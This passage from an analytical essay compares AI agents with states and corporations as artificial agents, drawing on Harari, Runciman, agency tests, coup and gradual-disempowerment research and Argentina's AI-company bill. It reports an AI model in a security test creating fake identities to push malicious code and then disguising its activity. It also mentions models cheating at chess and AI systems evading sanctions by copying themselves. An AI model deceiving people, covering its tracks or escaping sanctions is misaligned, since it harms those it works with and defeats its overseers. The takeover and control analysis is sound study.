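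A simple chess program can also be made to fit this pattern, but List excludes it, as he does the thermostat, because a mechanical description would work just as well. For the chess program, that description is a rule that assigns one next position to every position on the board.

Firms and states do better, since social scientists rely on aims to explain how these groups behave. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that a group must be organised to act flexibly as its goals require. A committee that meets once a year to sign the same form would not qualify.

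AI agents often behave in ways that are hard to explain without attributing aims to them. Fourie describes a cyber-security test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A list of the model's calculations would not explain why it did this, but the behaviour makes sense if the model was trying to get the code approved and had some representation of what the maintainer would believe.

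List also cites some evidence from inside language models, where Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units that reliably encoded places and dates. He points to Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that a model trained only to predict words may still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. A model's words may correspond to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls the evidence on AI personhood "surprisingly inconclusive" and notes that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant details in the wording of a request. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, whose work Fourie summarises, deny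 that large language models are agents at all. They argue that an agent must maintain its own boundary with its surroundings, and that its standards of success must come from its own need to survive, as a living thing's do.

The objection about irrelevant details is the most useful of the three because researchers can test it. If rewording a request changes the aims a model appears to have, those aims explain little of its behavior. But this sensitivity to wording is a matter of degree, and companies are inconsistent too. The other two objections are also a problem for Runciman, because if aims require conscious meaning or a living body, companies don't have them either. So neither objection makes AI less of an agent than a corporation.

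### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, without mentioning minds, roughly as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

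Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can step left or right. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose only three times in four and otherwise slips to the other side. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and stepping left 30 per cent.

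Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four. The cheese is still just as likely to be on the right, but stepping left now gets it 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches to stepping left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always steps right would have done just as well before the change, but it fails because it keeps stepping right.

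A fixed rule fails in the same way as the clockwork mouse. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. If Robodebt's notices had begun to cost more in appeals than they brought in, the averaging rule would have kept producing them until officials stopped it.

A board of directors passes the test, since the three directors with the plant would probably add a condition to their policy or vote differently if they learned that closures drove away their best customers. It is less clear whether the board has adapted or only its members have. Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer to such questions depends on what a model of the system includes. They discuss a common design for learning programs, in which a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" chooses actions based on those predictions. A detailed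 model of the program contains two agents with different goals, a coarser one contains a single agent, and both are accurate. By the same reasoning, we can describe three directors who adapt or one board that does. The test therefore can't settle whether a company decides anything beyond what its people decide.

A trained model is harder to classify because its weights usually stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues say that the model by itself generally fails their test, since it would act differently only if someone retrained it. They count the training process as the agent. Similarly, a thermostat is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently if it controlled a cooler instead of a heater.

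Adaptation during training does not by itself make the finished model an agent. If it did, the designers' foresight would make a thermostat an agent too. To find out whether a system is deciding now, we have to see whether it can still adjust. Adaptation during training does help explain where the model's aims came from, which is why Kenton and colleagues often include it when they look for goal-directed behaviour.

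Many AI agents can change what they do in response to the results of their actions, although their weights do not change. Suppose an agent uses a command that normally saves a file, but on this computer the command deletes it. The agent looks for the file, finds it missing, reads the manual and uses another command. The model could still be described as following a fixed pattern that turns one record of events into one command and a different record into another, but that description would also fit a person whose way of learning stayed the same while she learned something new. An agent that never sees the results of its actions cannot adapt to them, so it fails this test.

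The test also helps in judging Facebook's feed. Kenton and colleagues consider a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. This was meant to remove the incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model of the user came from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would alter the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. A feed that its owner keeps retraining on users' clicks is in a similar position. If angry posts stopped holding people's attention, it would start to promote something else. That is better support for Harari's reading of Myanmar than his remark that the algorithms could have chosen sermons, although this argument counts the retraining as part of the system.

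### Acting unattended

One test of agency is whether something can act without a person being involved at each step. A book fails because it does nothing until a reader acts on it. States and corporations have historically needed people at almost every step, but they can now automate some of their work, as Australia did with its Robodebt welfare debt scheme. An AI agent passes while it runs without supervision, and fails to the extent that a person actually reviews each step.

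The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that robots do not act independently even when nobody is reviewing them. He describes their work as collaboration between humans and machines, because people start, supervise and manage it. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is making choices, even if it waits for instructions the rest of the time, a bit like a hibernating animal. He imagines a drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody listed in advance. Nyholm's description fits a system that needs a new instruction every few minutes much better than it fits the drone.

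*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree. A system that makes reasonable assumptions and carries on is more independent than one that repeatedly asks people to clarify what they want. This helps compare AI agents, but independence alone does not show that something makes decisions, since a thermostat also works without asking for clarification.

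### Giving an answer

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates being answerable from being blameworthy. Someone is answerable if others can sensibly ask them for the reasons that justify an act, and blame comes later if the answer is inadequate. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds that an agent is accountable only if others can obtain information, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction.

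States and corporations meet these requirements through people. A company's spokesperson can explain why it closed a plant, and a court can fine the company. *Five elements of group agency* treats an authorised spokesperson, or a voice the group constructs in some other way, as part of what lets a group make and keep commitments. States are harder to sanction, especially from abroad, but they pay compensation and defend their conduct before courts and commissions.

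An AI agent can produce an explanation in its own words, which no company can do without a person or a computer. A fluent explanation may not describe what led to the act, but that is also true of people's explanations. Sanctions are a bigger problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, and quotes an engineering manager as saying, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail". Developers can retrain a model after a mistake, but that is closer to repairing it than to holding it to account.

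*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so sanctions could deter them as they deter companies. It also acknowledges that a system might escape sanctions by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. Dishonest business owners do something similar when they let an indebted company fail and carry on under a new name, though copying software is much easier.

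| Test | Printed book | State | Corporation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | No: its words count as the author's or publisher's | Yes: a minister's signature can bind it | Yes: it owns, owes and sues in its own name | Generally no: its acts count as those of a person or company |
| Beliefs and aims | No: nothing it does needs them as an explanation | Yes, on List's view: they help explain wars and alliances | Yes, on List's view: they help explain prices and investments | Often: they explain its steps during a task, though rewording can change its behaviour |
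| Adaptation | No: the text stays the same whatever its effects | Yes: it can change a policy that backfires | Yes: it can change a price that loses money | Yes, if it sees the results of its actions; a model that doesn't see them needs retraining |
| Unattended action | No: a reader has to act | Seldom: officials do most of the work, but some systems are automatic | Sometimes: people do much of the work, but software can trade or rank posts | Yes when it runs unsupervised; less so when people review its steps |
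| Answerability | No: only its author or publisher can defend it | Yes, through officials, though sanctions are often weak | Yes: spokespeople give reasons and courts can fine it | Partly: it can offer reasons but has nothing of its own to lose |

### "First" and "third" can both be true

Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to decide depends on AI's ability to act unattended. AI can't be the first to pass the tests of beliefs and aims or adaptation, because companies pursued profits and adjusted their prices long before computers existed. It can't be the first to pass the tests of attribution or answerability either, because it still doesn't fully pass them. But a thermostat also acts unattended, so Harari's claim also requires AI to have aims or to adapt. The claim is most plausible if it means that AI is the first invention that works out how to pursue an aim and acts on the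 result with no human judgement in between.

Runciman's claim starts from attribution, which explains how a state or a corporation can act. If attribution required an agent to own its acts in law, AI would generally fail and there would be no third artificial agent. Runciman uses a looser sense, in which a person is anything to which we attribute human-like qualities, whether or not it can think. AI systems easily meet that standard, but so does a ship that its crew calls "she". His claim is much stronger if he also requires beliefs and aims, because states, corporations and AI agents can all pass that test and the ship can't.

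So AI can be the third kind of artificial agent with aims and the first that can pursue them without people. These claims conflict only if "agent" or "decide" must have the same meaning in both. Harari uses "decide" in two ways. He told Gardels that a democracy contains many organisations and corporations that "make decisions by themselves", meaning without permission from Washington. At Davos he used almost the same words for something AI can do and corporations can't, which is to make decisions without people.

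Runciman accepts most of what Harari's argument requires. He writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to "escape entirely from their human origins and make-up", and that thinking machines may change that. The remaining dispute is over how much it matters when humans are no longer involved.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Simple machines could act without people before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four connected units, each with a moving magnet that the machine was built to keep near the centre. If someone reversed a connection, so that a correction pushed a magnet the wrong way, the machine stepped through random settings until it found one that worked. It passes the test of adaptation because it adjusted to a change in the effects of its own actions, and the test of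 unattended action because nobody chose the new setting. It also meets Harari's condition that nobody laid down the choice in advance. Harari could call the homeostat an early AI, but he would then have to date the break in history to 1948 and to a machine that could only steady its own magnets.

Human judgement can also dwindle without disappearing. An official who has to approve 600 of a program's recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. She might catch an obvious mistake, but in most cases the program has effectively made the decision. If she had an hour for each case, she could reach her own view and treat the program's recommendation as advice. It is hard to say exactly where between an hour and 48 seconds the decision stops being hers.

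The best argument that AI differs in kind from states and corporations is that even a hurried official can refuse, and may do so because she recognises a name or loses patience with the whole scheme. Once no people are left in the process, nobody can refuse. This is a real change, but it also happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, so it does not distinguish AI from a simple automatic rule.

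AI differs from simpler automatic devices in how much judgement its work requires. A thermostat acts alone, but it only compares the temperature with a setting. A tax inspector has to weigh evidence, interpret vague rules and deal with cases nobody expected, and until recently only a person could do that. An AI agent can do some of this work alone. List similarly says that an automated train in a tunnel or a robot floor cleaner poses no new kind of risk, but a system that makes high-stakes decisions or moves freely in an uncontrolled environment does. Both the amount of human involvement and the difficulty of the judgement vary by degree, so there was probably no single moment when machines began to decide. But difficult judgement with very little human involvement is new, and that is enough to support most of Harari's claims.

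### Pigeons, dogs and the Catholic Church

*Nexus* includes an example that makes it hard to take "first nonhuman agent" literally. In an extract that CBS News published, Harari describes how American artillery accidentally shelled a battalion of more than five hundred American soldiers who were trapped behind German lines in October 1918. No runner could get through, so according to several accounts the battalion's commander, Major Charles Whittlesey, sent his position by an army pigeon called Cher Ami. A pigeon in flight has an aim, adjusts to the wind and acts without human judgement, and this one was part of an information network.

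Harari can answer the pigeon example well, because the pigeon chose its route but not the message or the artillery's response. A guard dog is a harder case, because it notices a stranger, judges whether he is a threat and may bite him before its owner wakes up. Harari could reply that nobody invented dogs, but breeders shaped them over many generations by choosing the ones that behaved well, without understanding their brains. Developers train models in a fairly similar way. The more important difference is that a dog can't read a loan application or write a law. Animals show that AI is not the first nonhuman agent people have put to work, but they don't show that anything nonhuman could do an official's job before AI.

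The Catholic Church is a problem for Runciman's count of AI as the third nonhuman agent because it is much older than the modern state. It owns property, pursues aims that outlast individual popes, changes its methods and answers through its officials. Runciman leaves it out, as he does Rome, because modern states and corporations are easier to copy. But parts of the medieval Church also spread by copying. In the twelfth century the Cistercian order founded hundreds of abbeys across Europe, each with its own abbot and all following the same rule. The abbeys remained branches of one Church, much as a multinational company's subsidiaries are branches of one firm.

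If the Church counts as an early corporation and Rome as an early state, AI is still the third kind of artificial agent, but the first two are far older than the seventeenth century. AI is third only if states and corporations are separate kinds. List groups them together as agents that run on social "hardware", so by his count AI is the second kind.

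## What each view implies for the risk of losing control

People can lose control of an institution even if nobody seizes it. Harari and Runciman both fear something like this. Harari thinks the trouble would start with the AI systems that people are putting to work inside banks, armies and ministries, while Runciman thinks it would start with states and corporations themselves, which could already do enormous harm before they had AI.

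### Harari's AI bureaucrats

Harari thinks films such as *The Terminator* have made people complacent, because they see no robot rebellion coming. He told Gardels that AI does not need to build an army, because people are putting it into systems that already exist. He compares AI to the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States. She would be helpless in the savannah, but inside the American legal system she is more powerful than all the world's lions, because she knows how to use that system.

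In Harari's account, an AI system inside a bank, a company or an army gains the power of the position it fills. People may still pull the triggers, but they will take their orders from what he calls "AI bureaucrats". When he said this in 2024, he described AI systems as brilliant in one narrow field and idiotic outside it. The best models are no longer that narrow, but his argument doesn't depend on narrowness, since a more versatile system can fill more positions.

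Gardels asked whether technology companies could switch off a dangerous system. Harari thinks that would work only for a small malfunction in one place, such as an unauthorised attempt to launch missiles. He expects billions of AI bureaucrats to work in the world's hospitals, schools and armies. He says switching them off would be like trying to pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution, because nobody can shut down all those institutions at once.

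But people would rarely need to switch everything off at once. A hospital could replace one faulty system and keep the rest, as long as its staff could do that system's work in the meantime. A hospital that still employs clerks who know how to book operations can manage without its booking system for a week, but one that dismissed them ten years ago probably can't. The danger Harari describes therefore grows as people lose the skills to do the work themselves.

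He thinks dictators should be especially afraid. Powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, he says, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. An AI system that learned to manipulate one paranoid ruler could control a whole country. Democracies spread decisions more widely and have courts, elections and a free press to correct mistakes.

"Losing control" can mean several things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. Harari's bureaucrats could do the last while treating most people quite well.

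### Runciman's dangerous institutions

States and corporations already "have the power to kill us all", Runciman writes, but have not yet done so. If nuclear war or the exhaustion of nature ends the world, he thinks states and corporations will have done it. In his conversation with Lewis, he argued that four dangers studied by existential risk researchers are all in the hands of states and corporations: AI, climate change, nuclear war, and biological attacks or accidents. If killer robots do attack us, he said, it will be because we lost control of our political and economic machines.

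Runciman expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI, and he notes that China, the United States, the European Union and India are already following different paths. His most worrying example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel will win, provided the other can still swerve. Runciman thinks AI weapons could have the same effect as throwing away the wheel, because a robot would press the button without hesitation. He told Lewis that China was investing heavily in such weapons to show that it had fewer humans involved than America did.

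That claim about China's motives is bold, since armies also want AI to act faster and save soldiers' lives. But the logic explains why a government might remove people from a decision so that no one can refuse, and if both governments do this, neither can back down.

Runciman also raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI systems will cooperate and leave people out. The better of his two reasons is that a state has always needed people, who "are the source of its ability to function". If AI could run a tax office or an army, a government would have less reason to care what its officials and soldiers thought. He also suggests that states, corporations and AI systems may have more in common with one another than with us, but this is a weak reason to expect cooperation, since two oil companies have a lot in common and still compete.

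### What people do inside an institution

People who work for an institution can obstruct it by refusing an order, as Runciman's reluctant button-pusher might, or by leaking, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. They can also strike or threaten to leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's six-person board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within days. The threat worked because the company could not run without them. But it also overrode a board whose job included keeping the technology safe, so human obstruction does not always make an institution safer.

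Fear of prison can also hold people back. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian translation of a Financial Times column, says that human chief executives have a "dual nature". They want their companies to succeed and fear bankruptcy, but they care more about their own freedom and happiness, and they dread ten years in prison. Prison means nothing to an AI system, and Harari suggests that one facing bankruptcy, which he compares to death, might do anything to avoid it. He cites the models that cheated at chess.

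He is right about prison, but the comparison with death is less convincing. By his own account AI feels nothing, so it cannot dread bankruptcy either. It would fight bankruptcy only if doing so served its goal, and people might be able to build limits into that goal. Prison is also a weak deterrent when hardly anyone goes there, and very few senior bankers did after the 2008 financial crisis. An executive's private interests can also make a company worse, for instance if he falsifies its accounts to protect his bonus.

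The dual nature matters more because a life outside the office gives people reasons of their own to disobey.

### The gate at Bornholmer Strasse

On the evening of 9 November 1989, an East German official mistakenly suggested at a press conference that East Germans could cross to the West at once. Thousands went to the Berlin Wall to try. Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel in the secret police, was the senior officer on duty at Bornholmer Strasse, the city's largest crossing. *The Surprising Human Factors Behind the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Sarotte, 2018) reconstructs his night from interviews, police files and television footage.

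Jäger made about thirty phone calls, mostly trying in vain to get new instructions. His superior, Colonel Rudi Ziegenhorn, kept telling him that nothing had changed. During one call, a more senior officer, unaware that Jäger was listening, asked whether he was simply a coward. Ziegenhorn later allowed him to let the worst troublemakers out, on condition that they never came back. Some of them were young parents who had only wanted a quick look at the West. The guards told them they could not return to their children, but Jäger disobeyed his orders and let them in.

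Shortly before 11.30 p.m., Jäger told Ziegenhorn that he was going to end all controls. Ziegenhorn objected, and Jäger ended the call. Two of his men began to open the main gate by hand, and the crowd pushed through.

Sarotte argues that the Wall would not have opened when and how it did without Jäger. Other officers later recalled that they had been eager to start shooting. Jäger's own motives were partly personal. He was tired and insulted, and he believed he was dying of cancer, although tests showed that he was not. Jäger credits the crowd, saying in NPR's *The Man Who Disobeyed His Boss And Opened The Berlin Wall* (2014) that its will was so great that he had no alternative. Both accounts may be right, since the crowd forced him to choose between shooting and opening the gate, and he chose to open it.

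Jäger's refusal is poor evidence of how often people refuse orders. The Wall lasted 28 years because its guards generally obeyed, and 136 people died there, according to historians cited by NPR. His case is better evidence of how someone can come to refuse. He had cheered when the Wall went up, but anger, exhaustion and pity for other people's children changed what he was willing to do. An automatic gate under Ziegenhorn's control would have stayed shut that night, though a machine would not have been eager to shoot, as some of the officers were.

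### Twenty officials and an unlawful order

An invented example shows how replacing officials could weaken this check. Suppose a president orders the unlawful arrest of opposition leaders. Twenty officials must each carry out part of the order, and it fails if any one of them refuses. Each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the order fails almost two times in three even though each official is very likely to obey.

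If the president replaces 15 of them with AI systems that always comply, only five people can still refuse, and the chance of success rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent.

The AI systems might sometimes refuse too. But if they are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all refuse or all comply. If they refuse together 5 per cent of the time, the 15 copies add only as much protection as one more official. The order then has a 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent, chance of succeeding.

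| Who has to carry out the order | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 officials, each refusing independently 5% of the time | 36% |
| 5 such officials and 15 AI systems that always comply | 77% |
| 5 such officials and 15 copies that refuse together 5% of the time | 74% |
| 5 such officials and 15 copies that refuse together 50% of the time | 39% |
| 5 such officials and three different AI models, five copies of each, with each model refusing independently 50% of the time | 10% |

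The result depends heavily on the assumption that officials decide independently. If all 20 always made the same decision and refused 5 per cent of the time, the order would succeed 95 per cent of the time without any AI. Real officials' decisions are partly linked, because they share training and fears, and one refusal may encourage another. The president might also dismiss anyone who refused and find a replacement who would comply. Robodebt ran for years although many people in the government could have objected, so even a long chain of officials can be a weak check.

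Developers could also build AI that refuses more often than people do. To give as much protection as the 15 officials they replaced, the copies would have to refuse about 54 per cent of the time. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which most models refused more than 90 per cent of requests that would violate the laws of war. At a 90 per cent refusal rate, the president's order would succeed only 8 per cent of the time.

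But the violations in that experiment were easy to recognise. A president who wanted people arrested might instead ask one system for a list of addresses and another for a bus timetable, and neither request would reveal the arrests. People can also miss the purpose of an order divided among them, though they may learn it from colleagues. It is also hard to say which orders an AI system should refuse. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that we expect human subordinates to question an order to harm innocent civilians, but people disagree about the limits in other cases. A system that refuses too readily could block a lawful order from an elected government.

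The president's choice of AI may matter most. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Among other measures, they propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. With the same 50 per cent refusal rate, three models that decide independently would cut the order's chance of success from 39 to 10 per cent (last two rows of the table). In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

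### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need workers, soldiers and taxpayers and so cannot neglect people entirely. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour.

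AI could end institutions' dependence on people without any sudden takeover. Firms that let AI make decisions may outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. As AI does more of the work, people earn less and have less influence as customers. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Culture could change too. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

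The security forces are the closest parallel to the 20 officials. A government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI could do much of their work, and better surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it began.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if state support replaces people's lost wages, they become more dependent on the government at a time when it has less need of them.

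In this account, people could lose control without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments only have to follow their own incentives. This could happen even if those who call AI a social technology are right that it is not an agent. The account depends on AI being able to do the work without people, an ability Harari stresses, but the pressure to use it this way comes from competition between companies and between states, as Runciman would expect.

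*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. These teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. An institution could therefore drift far from human values without replacing anyone.

### Would people notice and resist?

The most detailed reply comes from Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the report on coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages could disappear but points out that some people would still earn income from capital, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He therefore expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to end up with power, rather than humans losing it entirely.

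He doubts that this small group would go on to lose its own power if AI were aligned, meaning that it did what people really wanted. Its members would be few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. Since the change would be slow, people could deal with problems as they appeared.

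Davidson's reply is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but much less reassuring to people outside the small group that would keep it. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled an AI-run state, almost everybody else would have lost control. Those at the top might not keep real power either. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, although the king does not decide how to spend it. But English kings noticed they were losing that power, because it took a civil war and a revolution to remove it. This supports Davidson's view that rulers see such threats coming.

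*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. The feedback loops in these scenarios only make things worse, whereas in real societies people notice what is happening, organise and push back. Jedlička expects people's anticipation of advanced AI to cause major disruption, possibly before the technology arrives. Fear of AI could transform politics whether or not the fear is accurate, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making customers withdraw their money.

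That is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that competition would wear it down. Who is right probably depends on timing. A strike by dock workers is powerful while ships need them, but nearly useless once the port is automated. Davidson's advice to wait until the problems appear is therefore risky, because by the time people understand the problems well, they may have little power to act.

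### Batavia and the lessons of history

Runciman's comparison might suggest that people can survive AI because they survived states and corporations, though he does not say this himself. Harari's claim that AI is new might suggest the opposite, that history is no guide. He comes close to saying so in the closing lines of his column, quoted in La Nación (2026), where he warns of an "AI state" for which the historical record offers no analogy. But he still draws on history in the same column, which relies on a story from the seventeenth century.

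Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cited the Dutch East India Company to support his plan for companies run by AI. Harari replies that the company had its most catastrophic effects far from Amsterdam. In 1619 it conquered the port of Jayakarta, now Jakarta, burned it down, and built Batavia, the headquarters of its Asian empire, on the site. Historians call it a company-state because it was a private body that governed people in the interests of its shareholders. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company slaughtered the inhabitants of the Banda Islands because they resisted its demand that they trade with nobody else.

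The history of the Dutch East India Company counts against inferring that people will be safe with AI because they survived states and corporations. The company's shareholders in Amsterdam did very well, but most of the people of Banda did not survive its conquest of their islands. The company still needed workers to grow nutmeg, so it brought in enslaved people from elsewhere. An institution's need for labour protects only those it can't easily replace. If AI makes nearly everyone replaceable, most people may end up closer to the position of the Bandanese than to that of the shareholders. The record of survival is also short, since no state had nuclear weapons until 1945 and people have therefore lived with institutions able to destroy civilisation for only about eighty years.

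The story also weakens Harari's contrast between human executives and AI. Everyone who ran the Dutch East India Company had a dual nature, but that did not save the islanders. The company's officers were thousands of miles from home, stood to gain from conquest and had little reason to fear that a Dutch court would imprison them for it. Fear of punishment restrains people only when a court is willing to punish them. Harari can fairly reply that an AI system would have little reason to fear prison anywhere.

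The opposite inference fails too, because the company's history helps explain what makes an artificial agent dangerous. The Dutch state had given the company the right to wage war and make treaties, and the people it ruled could not remove it. Governments have since become more careful about what they let companies do. As Runciman told Lewis, even the most powerful companies today have neither an army nor a currency, and the US Treasury quickly stopped Facebook's plan to launch one.

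History is least helpful for judging institutions that need no people. Dutch rule in Indonesia relied on Indonesian workers and soldiers, and Indonesians ended it in the late 1940s after a long struggle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. By that test, the people of Jakarta lost control of their city for about three centuries, but not permanently. Harari expects an AI state to be even harder to rebel against. Past rebellions can't show whether he is right, because every government so far has needed people to defend it.

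### Warning signs and remedies

On Harari's view, the warning sign is an office in which AI makes the decisions and nobody can correct it. His main remedy is to rely on the institutions that already correct human rulers, such as courts and a free press, and he opposes legal personhood for AI. He also advises people to understand the problem before they rush to solve it, which is sensible but conflicts with his warning that AI bureaucrats will soon be too widespread to remove. If that warning is right, people will have to set some limits before they fully understand the problem.

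Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would make his warning sign easier to detect: how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws are becoming. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing the revenue it generates. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others.

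Runciman's view implies that people should watch the institutions that own the AI. A government that automates its chain of command would be a warning sign even if the software worked perfectly, and so would a company that acquired its own army. His remedy is better institutional design. He told Lewis that people should prevent nuclear war by avoiding reckless presidents, but also by changing the organisation that turns the press of a button into a launch. He thinks the structure of a company's board deserves as much attention as its algorithms.

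The two approaches can conflict. Limiting AI companies takes a strong state, but a state also has much to gain from officials who cannot refuse orders. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson suggested limiting both by having AI systems follow the law rather than the commands of a president or chief executive, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Leaders who want obedient systems would have little reason to agree to this, so others would have to insist on it while the leaders still depended on them.

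## Companies run by AI as a test in law

Milei's plan for companies run by AI extends the rule that a company is a separate person in law from its owners. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled that rule in 1896 in *Salomon v Salomon*. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had sold his business to a company he had just set up. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each because the law required seven shareholders. The company still owed him £10,000 of the price, secured on its assets. When it failed, nothing was left for its ordinary suppliers. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name, so Salomon should pay the suppliers himself. The Lords disagreed and ruled that he was not liable for the company's debts.

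Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested, but creditors can't take their homes. Someone still has to act for the company, and human directors do that. Limited liability protected Salomon as a shareholder, but it does not protect a director who commits fraud. A British court can send that director to prison or ban him from running companies for up to 15 years.

If an AI system took the director's place, the company could still own property and owe debts. If the system decided to buy a warehouse, the company could still pay the seller, and a legislature could make the system's electronic signature binding on the company. If the system lied to a lender to get the money, however, a court could fine the company but would have no director to imprison.

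Many company laws do not allow AI to run a company without human directors. The United Kingdom requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware requires all of a corporation's directors to be human. These directors could still approve whatever an AI system proposed, but they would have to answer for it.

### What Argentina's bill said

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul company law on 29 May 2026. Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, then promised in the Financial Times to create a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate. Compact dates this to 3 June, and Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) to 4 June. These corporations could have human shareholders but would not need them. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the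 Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes Milei as calling limited liability "a precondition for their existence".

The bill contains two separate arrangements. The first is the automated company, which does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. Its name must include the word "Automated", as the law firm Marval explains in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The second is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO's rules are written into software that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its members hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares.

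News reports conflict on whether the bill required a human. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) says that the original text did not require one. Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) cites legal analyses which found that even a DAO, the most autonomous form, needed a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

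The bill supports Stanciuc on DAOs, because Article 260 requires a DAO's administrators to be human and the public registry to record their appointment. Sturzenegger nevertheless told a Senate committee on 24 June that DAOs are managed by AI, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). The gap that iProfesional describes seems to have been in the rules for automated companies, which could leave administrative decisions to AI without naming a responsible person. Even under those rules, a company with no employees may still have directors.

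The promoter's unlimited liability is also narrow. The promoter is the person who signs the founding document, and he answers only for obligations taken on while the DAO is being formed. Once the DAO is properly registered, outsiders can no longer pursue him for them. After that, anyone harmed by the DAO's software can claim only what the DAO owns, unless an administrator is liable. An administrator is liable only if he acted with intent, abused his powers, or broke the law, the DAO's rules or his instructions.

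### The case for personhood

Harari replied in the Financial Times on 8 June. He had warned at Davos in January that governments might one day grant AI legal personhood, but had not expected it within months. He wrote that personhood would give AI "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). An AI-run company could hire people, sue them and donate to political campaigns without any human deciding to. Harari accepts that such companies might create enormous wealth, but objects that personhood would give AI access to much more than markets.

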